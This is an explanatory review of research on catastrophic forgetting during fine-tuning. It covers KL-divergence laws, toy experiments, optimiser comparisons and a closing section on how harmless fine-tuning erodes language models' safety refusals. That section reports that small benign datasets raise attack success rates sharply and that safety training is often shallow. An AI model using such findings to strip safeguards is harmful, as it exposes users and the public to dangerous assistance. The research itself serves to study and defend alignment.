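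Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, and drew a learning–forgetting frontier for each method. With reinforcement learning, the model improved at the new task and lost almost nothing on the old ones. With SFT, it reached similar performance on the new tasks only by losing older abilities, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a large loss. They found the same difference in a robot model with seven billion weights that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

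The models' internal activity also changed less under reinforcement learning. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, the similarity score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means that a model relates Wikipedia passages to each other exactly as before. The difference between the two methods therefore probably goes beyond the format of the answers.

SFT's trade-off between learning a new task and keeping general abilities did not change between 3 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started with better general abilities, but they still lost a substantial part of them when trained to high accuracy on the chemistry questions. A pattern that does not depend on size over this range is more likely to appear in a small network too.

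### ParityMNIST

Finding the cause required far more training runs than Shenfeld and colleagues could afford with language models. They therefore built ParityMNIST, which uses a network with about 540,000 weights, more than 5,000 times smaller than the smallest Qwen model in the study. The experiment has three steps:

1. Pretrain the network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 pictures of clothes together. An extra input tells it which kind of picture it is looking at. For a digit, any answer that is correctly even or odd counts as right, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all good answers to a picture of a 4. The pretraining labels are random choices among the right answers.
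2. Fine-tune the network on digits alone. In SFT, the labels follow one arbitrary rule, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. In reinforcement learning, the network gets a reward for any right answer.
3. Test it on clothes to see how much it has forgotten.

Each run took so little compute that the researchers could collect about 500 results per method, counting networks they saved partway through training. The small network reproduced the pattern, keeping more of its ability to recognise clothes under reinforcement learning than under SFT at the same accuracy on digits.

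Permuted MNIST could not have produced this result because it lacks two features of ParityMNIST, pretraining and a choice between right answers. Its network starts from random weights, so it has no earlier way of answering the new task that training could preserve or disturb. Each picture also has only one right answer, so all networks that master the new task must give nearly the same outputs on it. A language model can solve an equation in many ways, so it can reach the same score with answers that are close to those it gave before training or far from them.

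### Forgetting as a function of KL divergence

Suppose the pretrained network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2 when it sees a 4. Reinforcement learning has nothing to correct here. SFT with the label 0 might leave it with a probability of 0.96 for the 0 and 0.01 for each of the other four. Both networks are always right about even and odd, but the second has moved a long way:

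KL(before, after) = 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.96) + 4 × 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.01) ≈ 2.1

Shenfeld and colleagues measured this divergence on pictures from the new task only. When they plotted forgetting against it, the results for reinforcement learning and for two different SFT labellings all fell on one curve. They describe the fit with R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. They also tried other measures of how much the network had changed:

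| Measure of change | R² in ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, before to after | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, after to before | 0.93 |
| Total absolute change in the output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Squared change in the weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activity | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Total absolute change in the weights | 0.34 |

The fourth measure is close to the quantity that EWC penalises. Its moderate score may partly explain EWC's uneven results, since a network can move far by this measure and forget little, or the reverse.

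A developer can compute the KL measure during fine-tuning, without any old data.

A correlation alone would not show that KL divergence itself matters, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested a prediction. If forgetting depends on the distance from the old outputs, SFT should do best with the always-correct labels closest to those outputs. These ideal labels can be found by removing the wrong answers and scaling up the rest in proportion. For a picture of a 4, if the network's probabilities were 0.5 for 4, 0.3 for 8 and 0.2 for 9, the ideal labels would be 4 with a probability of 0.625 and 8 with 0.375. SFT on such labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself, which suggests that the choice of answers mattered more than the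 training method.

There is also a mathematical argument for why reinforcement learning stays close to the old outputs. At each step it reweights answers that the model already gives, and does not pull the model toward answers from elsewhere. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it converges to

the model with the smallest KL(after, before) among all models that are always right

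Neural networks do not generally satisfy these assumptions. The theorem also uses the second measure in the table, although the first predicted forgetting best. The proof makes the explanation more plausible but does not guarantee that it is correct for a real model.

### How well the law fits language models

In the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise, because they could only estimate KL divergence and accuracy. That may be right, but other causes could also contribute to the 29 per cent of variance that the curve leaves unexplained. The ParityMNIST experiment predicted the right relation but made it look stronger than it was in the language models.

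Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the law on other models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow precise instructions, answer general knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average loss on other tasks. They used two kinds of SFT. In one, the model learned from its own correct answers, which it had written before training began. In the other, it learned from the correct answers of a much larger model. These are the losses in points for the two smallest models, with the KL divergence in brackets:

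| Model and new task | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52) | 26.2 (61) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 (39) | 28.9 (48) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 (797) | 24.2 (1,255) | −0.6 (71) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25) | 6.2 (48) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
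| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 (896) | 29.5 (847) | 0.9 (35) |

Reinforcement learning again caused by far the least forgetting. Across all 18 results, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). KL divergence therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting here, compared with 71 per cent in the Qwen experiments and 96 per cent in ParityMNIST.

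This comparison somewhat understates how well the law fits. The figure of 0.27 assumes a straight line, while Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, which can follow the data more closely. The correlation also combines tasks with very different scales. Under SFT, training on arithmetic produced KL divergences of several hundred or more, but not correspondingly more forgetting than training on general knowledge. Within a single new task, the figures in the table give correlations of 0.75 for instructions (R² = 0.56) and 0.90 for each of the other two (R² = 0.81).

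But each task has only six results, and the high values come mostly from the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of six cases. A developer can apparently use KL divergence to detect that a model has moved dangerously far on a given task, but not to choose reliably between two SFT datasets or to compare damage across tasks.

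The result for ideal labels did not carry over to language models either. Taking a model's own answers and discarding the wrong ones is, in principle, how one samples the ideal labels of ParityMNIST. When Chen and colleagues trained language models this way, the models forgot a lot and, as the large divergences show, moved far from their starting point (first column of the table). The likely reason is the number of possible outputs. ParityMNIST has only ten, so randomly sampled labels soon represent the ideal probabilities well. A language model can write an enormous number of different answers, but it saw at most five per question, twice each, so it could memorize those at the expense of all the others it might have given.

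Generating new answers at the start of every pass over the data solved most of this problem. Qwen models trained this way were at least as accurate on the new task as models trained with ordinary SFT, and they forgot little or nothing. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning from answers generated by the current model, or a recent version of it, protects old abilities. They also ruled out two other features of reinforcement learning as the explanation. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Models trained with a simpler version of reinforcement learning, which did not compare each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers, learned less but forgot about as little.

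### One toy model, two predictions

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy data with an experiment even smaller than ParityMNIST. The model is a probability curve on a line, and the target is another curve, with one hump representing old knowledge and another representing the new task. SFT corresponds to minimising KL(target, model), which penalises the model for missing any part of the target. Reinforcement learning corresponds to minimising KL(model, target), which penalises the model for putting probability where the target has little.

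The model first had a single hump, placed over the old knowledge. By the time it had learned the new task to a fixed level, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump under SFT and 0.70 under reinforcement learning, so SFT caused slightly less forgetting. The model then started with two humps, one over the old knowledge and a spare one some way from the new task. This time it lost 0.12 of the old overlap under SFT. Reinforcement learning moved the spare hump to the new task and left the old one almost untouched.

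The version with two humps is probably closer to a pretrained language model, because such a model already produces many kinds of answers. Someone who had tried only the first version would have wrongly predicted which method forgets less. But even in the second version, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as the researchers moved the new task further from the spare hump.

ParityMNIST cannot show this limit because it contains only one pair of tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that a KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs stable on new data, protects an old task only if that task's data is close enough to the new data. If the tasks are distant, the model's outputs could stay almost the same on the new data and change greatly on the old.

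Later results are mixed on both the law and the role of on-policy data. When *Simple Recipe Works* replaced reinforcement learning with SFT in its robot models, severe forgetting returned, as the law would suggest. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also found that language models' helpfulness and safety scores fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew, but larger models lost less at the same divergence. A curve fitted to a small model may therefore overestimate the loss in a large one.

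*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two training methods that had shifted a model's outputs by almost exactly the same amount. The model kept 83 per cent of its old performance under one method and 95 per cent under the other. The study used a different measure of shift from the KL law's, so it does not test the law directly, but its result is a reason not to rely on any single number. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studied a Qwen model of the same size as Shenfeld and colleagues' and found that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting. It also found that reinforcement learning left more of the model's internal circuits intact but taught it the new task more slowly.

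*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found no consistent benefit from on-policy data in distillation, where a model learns to match another model's probabilities. The learning rate mattered more. With one common training objective, lowering it removed most of the forgetting and left accuracy on the new task about the same. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate for SFT on a model's own answers, the model forgot less but also learned the new task less well, even with more passes over the data. A low rate may have been enough in distillation because a whole set of probabilities for each word gives the model much more information than a single fixed answer.

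### A mechanism that survived the move

Small experiments can also predict which mechanism will matter. Mehta and colleagues linked low forgetting in small pretrained networks to flat minima. If flat minima cause the low forgetting and don't just correlate with it, pretraining a language model toward flatter minima should make it forget less later.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They started from Mirzadeh and colleagues' approximation, in which forgetting depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the error surface curves in the direction they move.

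Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, aims to reduce the curvature. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error most.
2. Compute the slope of the error at that worse point.
3. Go back to the original weights and update them with that slope.

The model thus learns to have a low error in a whole neighbourhood of its weights. The method roughly doubles the cost of training.

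Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW, a version of Adam. They then fine-tuned the models on five kinds of data and compared the frontiers. SAM led to less forgetting throughout, although its models were no better and sometimes worse before fine-tuning. In the 60-million-weight model with the longest pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on pretraining text by about 0.5 after AdamW and 0.1 after SAM. SAM's advantage grew with the length of pretraining. SAM also worked better than AdamW when each was combined with EWC.

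A more direct test also supported the curvature explanation. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers compared the actual loss with the approximation's prediction. The approximation usually predicted too much forgetting, especially at high fine-tuning rates, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as an estimate. But SAM did reduce the curvature in the direction fine-tuning moved the weights.

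To check this at a larger size, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They used SAM only for a final 50 billion tokens, because the last part of pretraining had mattered most in the small models. At the same level of learning, SAM reduced forgetting by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems, 22 per cent on another and 35 per cent on instructions. It also reduced by 40 per cent the damage done by storing each weight in only 4 bits to save memory.

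The mechanism therefore carried over to the larger model, but the types of data that benefited most changed. Among the 60-million-weight models, SAM had helped most with code and music data and least with instructions. In the billion-weight model, it helped most with instructions and not at all with music. Model size may not be the only reason, because forgetting was measured by loss on pretraining text in the small models and by benchmark scores in the large one.

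### A ranking that reversed

Even a carefully run small experiment can lead to the wrong choice for a larger model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer training algorithm that several developers have used for leading models. AdamW adjusts each weight's update separately, while Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions.

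They pretrained models with 30 to 600 million weights on different amounts of text, fine-tuned them on four datasets, and compared the frontiers. This took nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon always gave a lower loss than AdamW at the end of pretraining. After fine-tuning, models pretrained with Muon had the better trade-off only if pretraining had been short. Beyond a certain amount of text, models pretrained with AdamW forgot less as they learned the new data.

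The next table shows the smallest tested amount of pretraining, in tokens per weight, at which AdamW came out ahead:

| Weights | Instructions | School mathematics | Music | Advanced mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

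A researcher might well train at the usual 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, Muon would win on all four datasets in models with 30, 60 or 100 million weights, but AdamW would win on all four in a model with 600 million. Adding more small models at the same ratio would only make the wrong prediction for the larger model look more certain.

Multiplying the ratios by the model sizes gives total token counts, which follow a simpler pattern. For advanced mathematics, the reversal comes at 9.6 billion tokens in the smallest model, 4.8, 4 and 6 billion in the next three, and 6 billion in the largest. The total number of tokens may therefore predict the reversal better than the ratio does, at least in this range. OLMo-2-1B's 4 trillion tokens are far beyond the reversal points by either measure, but the study included no model of that size to test whether AdamW stays ahead.

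Li and colleagues also tested whether reducing forgetting would remove the reversal. They fine-tuned the 60-million-weight models again with 10 to 30 per cent replay, and separately with EWC at four strengths. Both methods reduced forgetting and could delay the reversal, in some cases from 80 to 320 tokens per weight. AdamW still did better at large amounts of pretraining on every dataset, except that with EWC on advanced mathematics, Muon did better again at 2,560 tokens per weight, the largest amount tested. For models pretrained with Muon, the choice of fine-tuning algorithm made little difference, so the cause seems to lie in pretraining.

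Spare capacity might seem to explain why long pretraining makes models more fragile, but it does not explain why the algorithms differ. Li and colleagues suggest another measure, which looks at how safely the right next token leads the others:

margin-to-spread ratio = (score of the right token − average score of the wrong ones) / (standard deviation of the wrong scores)

The right token's lead can be measured by subtracting the wrong tokens' average score from its score, then dividing by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. If the right token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, this ratio is 4. When the ratio is high, a small disturbance is less likely to push a wrong token to the top. Across 72 pretrained models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with tolerance of random noise in the weights. Models trained with Muon had a higher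 ratio than those trained with AdamW after short pretraining, but a lower one after long pretraining.

They then used a toy memory, a single matrix that learns to link random pairs of vectors, to look for the cause of this change. For ordinary gradient descent, which follows the slope without rescaling it, they prove that the ratio after one step, relative to Muon's, rises toward 3π/8, or about 1.18, as the memory has to hold more pairs per dimension. In simulations, this relative ratio passed 1 at about five pairs per dimension. When they replaced gradient descent with a simplified first step of AdamW, however, it reached only 0.93 at the heaviest load. The toy memory therefore reproduces the trend seen in language models, but not AdamW's win over Muon.

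### When to trust a small experiment

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a useful way to sort these successes and failures. An experiment can save compute by using a smaller model, a different kind of training, or an outcome that is easier to measure. If the model is smaller, the effect may change with size. If the training or outcome is different, the experiment may measure something other than what the researcher meant to study. They give an example from privacy research, where researchers often fine-tune a model for several passes over the data instead of pretraining it for one. Models memorise repeated examples much more than examples they see once, so these tests exaggerate how much private data a pretrained model would reveal.

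When researchers use Permuted MNIST to study fine-tuning, they replace all three. If the prediction fails, nobody can tell which replacement caused the failure. ParityMNIST also replaces all three, but it keeps the two features that the explanation depends on. Watts and colleagues kept real text, real fine-tuning data and the same kind of network in their small models. Their main risk was that the results might not hold at larger sizes, which they could test with one larger model.

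Small experiments can also mislead because small models are harder to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 to 268 million weights, using many random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. About 8 per cent of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, the researchers could not find a reliable relation between size and loss. With 64, the relation was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of the larger models.

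When methods are compared in a small network at one learning rate or a few penalty strengths, the result may depend more on which method happened to suit those settings than on which is better. Testing more settings is practical at this scale, because one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or about 1,000 with 34 million.

Even when models are well tuned, predictions far beyond the tested sizes can be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues used transformers of up to 134 million weights to revisit whether the layers that rescale the network's internal values should come before or after its main operations. Within the tested sizes, placing them before worked better, in line with current practice. At larger sizes, this design stayed ahead if both designs were assumed to reach the same lowest loss eventually, but the fitted curves crossed if the lowest losses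 could differ. Lourie and colleagues recommend relying on comparisons close to the tested sizes, and checking whether models become easier to tune as they grow and whether the fitted relation predicts the results of a larger model left out of the fit.

They also limit their advice to studies that keep the training data fixed. When the data is fixed, models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, so the loss can replace many separate tests. Fine-tuning changes the data, so two fine-tuned models with the same loss on pretraining text may have lost different abilities. A study of forgetting therefore has to test the abilities directly.

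These conditions suggest a fairly demanding design for an experiment on forgetting. The small model should start from pretraining on the kind of data the large one will learn from, and the new task should allow as many right answers as the real one does. The researcher should tune each method separately, compare whole frontiers, and vary both model size and the amount of pretraining, since the comparison of Muon and AdamW shows that varying only one can hide a reversal in their ranking. König and colleagues say that small models alone can never establish that a result holds at a larger size, so the experiment needs at least one larger test. Some abilities also appear only above a certain size, and experiments on smaller models can't measure how easily fine-tuning destroys them.

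## Is safety behaviour forgotten in the same way as other abilities?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Someone who later fine-tunes such a model on medical notes or customer conversations will usually expect it to keep this safety behaviour, along with other abilities such as French and arithmetic. Researchers usually measure safety behaviour with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. They use the term even when nobody attacks the model and the rate rises by accident.

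### How harmless data weaken refusals

A model that has only been pretrained will often answer a harmful request, because it has learned to continue almost any text. Developers then train it to refuse such requests in two stages. First, they fine-tune it on example conversations, some of which include refusals. Then they compare possible answers and use reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation to make the better ones more likely. The model learns when to refuse, but it keeps most of the knowledge it would need to comply.

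Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect a model's refusals. If the new data contain no harmful requests, every example shows the model doing what the user asked. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that training on such data is enough to weaken safety. After one pass over widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers, the attack success rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from below 6 per cent to between 12 and 32 per cent.

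Newer models have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five harmless datasets. Each run used only 1,600 examples, and most used LoRA. Before fine-tuning, for example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to set out a plan after training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, but still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems.

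In 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models, the attack success rate rose by at least 10 points. These are the results for seven of the original models, each with 15 LoRA runs:

| Model | Attack success rate before, per cent | Runs with a rise of 10 points or more | Rate after those runs, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 9 | 34–59 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 9 | 46–92 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 4 | 18–24 |
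| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 10 | 12–48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 9 | 23–34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 7 | 13–36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 9 | 13–22 |

The kind of training data made a large difference. Training on Alpaca caused a rise of this size in all 21 runs on these models, training on a second collection of instructions did so in 18, and training on programming instructions did so in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions had little effect, except that mathematics raised OLMo's rate by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up to 26 points apart, so a single run doesn't reliably show the risk. Qwen3's largest version lost less than its smallest, but it still lost more than 10 points in every run on instruction data.

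### Safety first or safety last

Showing that safety is unusually fragile requires a comparison with another ability, not just a rise in the attack success rate. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They trained the pretrained version of Llama-2 7B on one capability task and one safety task, in both orders, and measured how much accuracy fell on the first task.

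The capability tasks were school science questions (ARC) and two sets of commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0). In the safety tasks, the model had to judge whether statements about social groups were toxic (ToxiGen), answer questions without relying on stereotypes (BBQ), or respond well to criticism of an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). These are the losses in points:

| Capability task | Safety task | Capability lost, when learned first | Safety lost, when learned first |
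|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGen | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGen | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

The safety task lost more than the capability task in every pair, with an average loss of 17.9 points compared with 3.8. Part of the gap comes from how much each task had to lose. The model answered 61 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in CommonsenseQA 2.0 correctly, and guessing gives about 50, so it had about 11 points to lose. Training on BBQ removed about two thirds of these. In the reverse order, BBQ lost only about a fifth of its lead over guessing. In the other eight pairs, the safety task still lost more when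 losses are measured as a share of this lead.

The format of the answers also seems to matter. BBQ has lettered answers, like ARC and CommonsenseQA, and accuracy on it fell far more after training on those two than after training on the yes-or-no questions. ToxiGen has two possible answers, and accuracy on it fell most after CommonsenseQA 2.0, which also has two. In half of the BBQ questions, the text gives too little information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, whereas science questions always have an answer. Some of the loss may therefore come from a newly learned habit of always giving a definite answer. A model with that habit would get the clear half of BBQ right and the unclear half wrong, which would explain why its accuracy fell to 55 per cent after ARC and 51 per cent after CommonsenseQA.

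Ung and colleagues also asked whether the damage falls equally on all the social groups in the safety tests. For each group they calculate

biased forgetting = points lost on questions about that group − points lost overall

The largest value, 10.1, occurred when CommonsenseQA 2.0 followed ToxiGen. The worst-affected group lost about 48 points, while the average loss was 38. Some group will always lose more than the average by chance, so the maximum alone proves little, and the ranking of the groups is better evidence. Statements about Muslims had the largest loss after each of the three capability tasks, and the rankings after different tasks agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.46.

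None of these tasks tests refusals. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested them in two chat models fine-tuned to complete code, summarise German news and answer science questions, in all six possible orders. On average, the attack success rate rose from 52 to 69 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 6 to 34 per cent in Llama-3-8B. Scores on the tasks learned earlier fell by at most about 2 points. A task's effect on safety depended on its place in the order. Science questions raised Llama's attack success rate to only 10 per cent when they came first, but the rate averaged 48 per cent when they came last.

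### A pattern missing from the smallest model

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which a model learns something unsafe and then receives safety training. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a language model on safe examples.
2. Fine-tune it on a mixture of unsafe examples, safe examples and ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about a passage.
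3. Train it on safe examples again.
4. Measure how well it can still reproduce each kind of answer from step 2.

LLaMA-7B forgot the unsafe answers much faster than the ordinary tasks. This difference was smaller in smaller models and absent in the smallest, GPT-2 Medium, which has 334 million weights. Models of all sizes forgot the ordinary tasks at similar rates, so the larger models differed only in how fast they forgot the unsafe answers. LLaMA's pretraining also differed from that of the GPT-2 models, but the trend appeared among the GPT-2 models too.

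The researchers suggest that the meaning of examples affects which ones larger models forget. In the bias test, the unsafe examples answered unclear questions with a stereotype, while the safe examples answered such questions with "unknown". A model that understands the questions well enough will start answering "unknown" to those in the unsafe examples too. When the safe examples covered a different kind of harm, the difference disappeared, and LLaMA forgot unsafe examples and ordinary tasks at about the same pace.

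Testing only GPT-2 Medium would have missed the pattern, and that model is more than 3,000 times the size of the MNIST network with two layers of 100 units. If the effect depends on understanding that the small network lacks, tuning a small benchmark more carefully or repeating it more times would not reveal the effect.

The model had also forgotten its biased answers less completely than it seemed. When Zhao and colleagues alternated between training on the mixed data and safety training, the biased answers returned as soon as the model saw the unsafe examples again, and in the long run it became more biased than before.

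Cao and colleagues more recently tested larger models. In Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, refusals weakened after every training run on instruction data but after none on mathematics or medicine, so the content of the new data still mattered at that size. The study included no model below 8 billion weights, so its results cannot show at what size this selectivity begins.

### What split MNIST leaves out

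In split MNIST, every task has a similar amount of data and the same amount of training. Safety training comes after pretraining on trillions of tokens and uses far less data, which might explain why models lose safety behaviour so easily. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 86 per cent. The same amount of fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of a model trained on science questions by only about 10 per cent. But late training on little data cannot be the whole explanation, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models learned their three tasks even later, from 5,000 examples each, and forgot very little of them.

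Safety behaviour also has a wider scope than a benchmark task. Telling a 4 from a 5 involves only pictures of those two digits, whereas safety behaviour has to work for every request, in any language and on any subject, and includes answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. In one difficult test, Llama-3-8B refused 72 per cent of such harmless requests before training on the three tasks and 12 per cent afterwards. The same training made it worse at refusing harmful requests, and a single forgetting score would hide the fact that the two abilities changed in opposite directions.

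New data can also conflict with safety training in a way that has no equivalent in split MNIST, where the label for a 0 stays correct whatever the network learns next. Every harmless instruction paired with a helpful answer trains the model slightly towards compliance. Guo and colleagues compared the examples whose effect on the weights most opposed the safety training, those that opposed it least, and a random selection. All three broke safety to a similar degree, so removing a few suspicious examples is unlikely to be enough to prevent the damage.

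Average scores are less informative for safety as well. A network that classifies 99 per cent of digits correctly is a good one, but a model that gives dangerous help once in a thousand harmful requests may still be a serious problem. If failures are independent, a test with 240 requests, the number that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, would find no failure in such a model 79 per cent of the time:

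0.999^240 ≈ 0.79

Safety losses also vary by type of harm. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* found that malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety declined most. Good results on the new task don't rule out these losses. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that scores safety alongside output quality and how well a model follows prompts, found that quality often stayed stable or improved while harmful behaviour returned.

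### Ordinary forgetting or a change of style?

One view is that later training erodes safety behaviour as it does any earlier task, by changing the weights it depends on. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting and found that established continual learning methods reduce it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's weights during training on 5,000 harmless examples and compared them with the weights of copies trained on harmful answers. The harmless training moved the weights steadily in the same direction as the harmful training. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then dropped below 1 even though the weights were changing more slowly. A developer who tests after a small update may therefore see little change in safety even when a little more training would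 cause a large drop.

Curvature helped to explain forgetting in small networks, but the evidence for safety behaviour is less consistent. Ung and colleagues found sharper minima after two of their three safety tasks, and curvature accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in later forgetting, though they had only six tasks. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the error surface for refusals about 100 times flatter in most layers, yet 100 examples were enough to undo the training. The surface was probably flat because a model that refuses with near certainty has slopes close to zero. The same effect made EWC's importance estimates too small on split MNIST. Low curvature at the end of safety training is therefore a poor sign of durability. During harmless fine-tuning, it rose elevenfold in part of the last layer.

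The other view is that safety training mostly changes how answers begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models' output probabilities for harmful answers differed from those of their pretrained versions mainly in the first few tokens. Starting the answers of the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, with "I cannot fulfill" cut its attack success rate from 69 to 5 per cent, because a text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching little more than an opening phrase. Reinforcement learning does not correct this, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful continuations that training would penalise.

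Both views predict more harmful answers after fine-tuning, so the attack success rate cannot separate them. Cao and colleagues looked inside the models instead. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests by the original model's internal activity, and then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Their measure is

separation = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless ones) / standard deviation of the scores

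At the end of the user's request, all 138 fine-tuned models kept between 97 and 113 per cent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one model that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last formatting token before the answer, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the others. Models whose attack success rate had risen more tended to keep less separation at this point (rank correlation −0.87). Harmful requests had moved closer to the harmless ones, which had stayed where they were.

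This resembles spurious forgetting, in which a model stops applying knowledge it still has. Judging by the probe results, the models could still recognise harm, though a probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe detects. The result also does not prove that anything safety training added survived. Pretraining data contains a great deal of text about crime and danger, so a model may have been able to recognise harmful requests before it was trained to refuse them. In that case, safety training added the link from recognition to refusal, and fine-tuning damaged that link.

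Easy recovery is ambiguous for the same reason. Guo and colleagues halved the attack success rate of fine-tuned models by starting the models' answers with a refusal, and take this as a sign that the safety-related knowledge is intact. But this also works on a pretrained Llama-2 that never had safety training, so its success is not evidence that any safety training remained. Their stronger evidence comes from decoding the activity of each layer into words. The signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, as it had before fine-tuning, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended higher.

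Shallowness does not seem to be the only problem, because safety training that reaches further into the answer can also be lost in later fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that the depth depends on the training method. Preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text almost three times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Mistral-7B to give fixed refusals, one of them also after an answer had begun harmfully. They then fine-tuned both on 10,000 harmless examples. Harmful answers rose from 16 to 85 per cent in the deeper version and from 24 to 87 per cent in the other.

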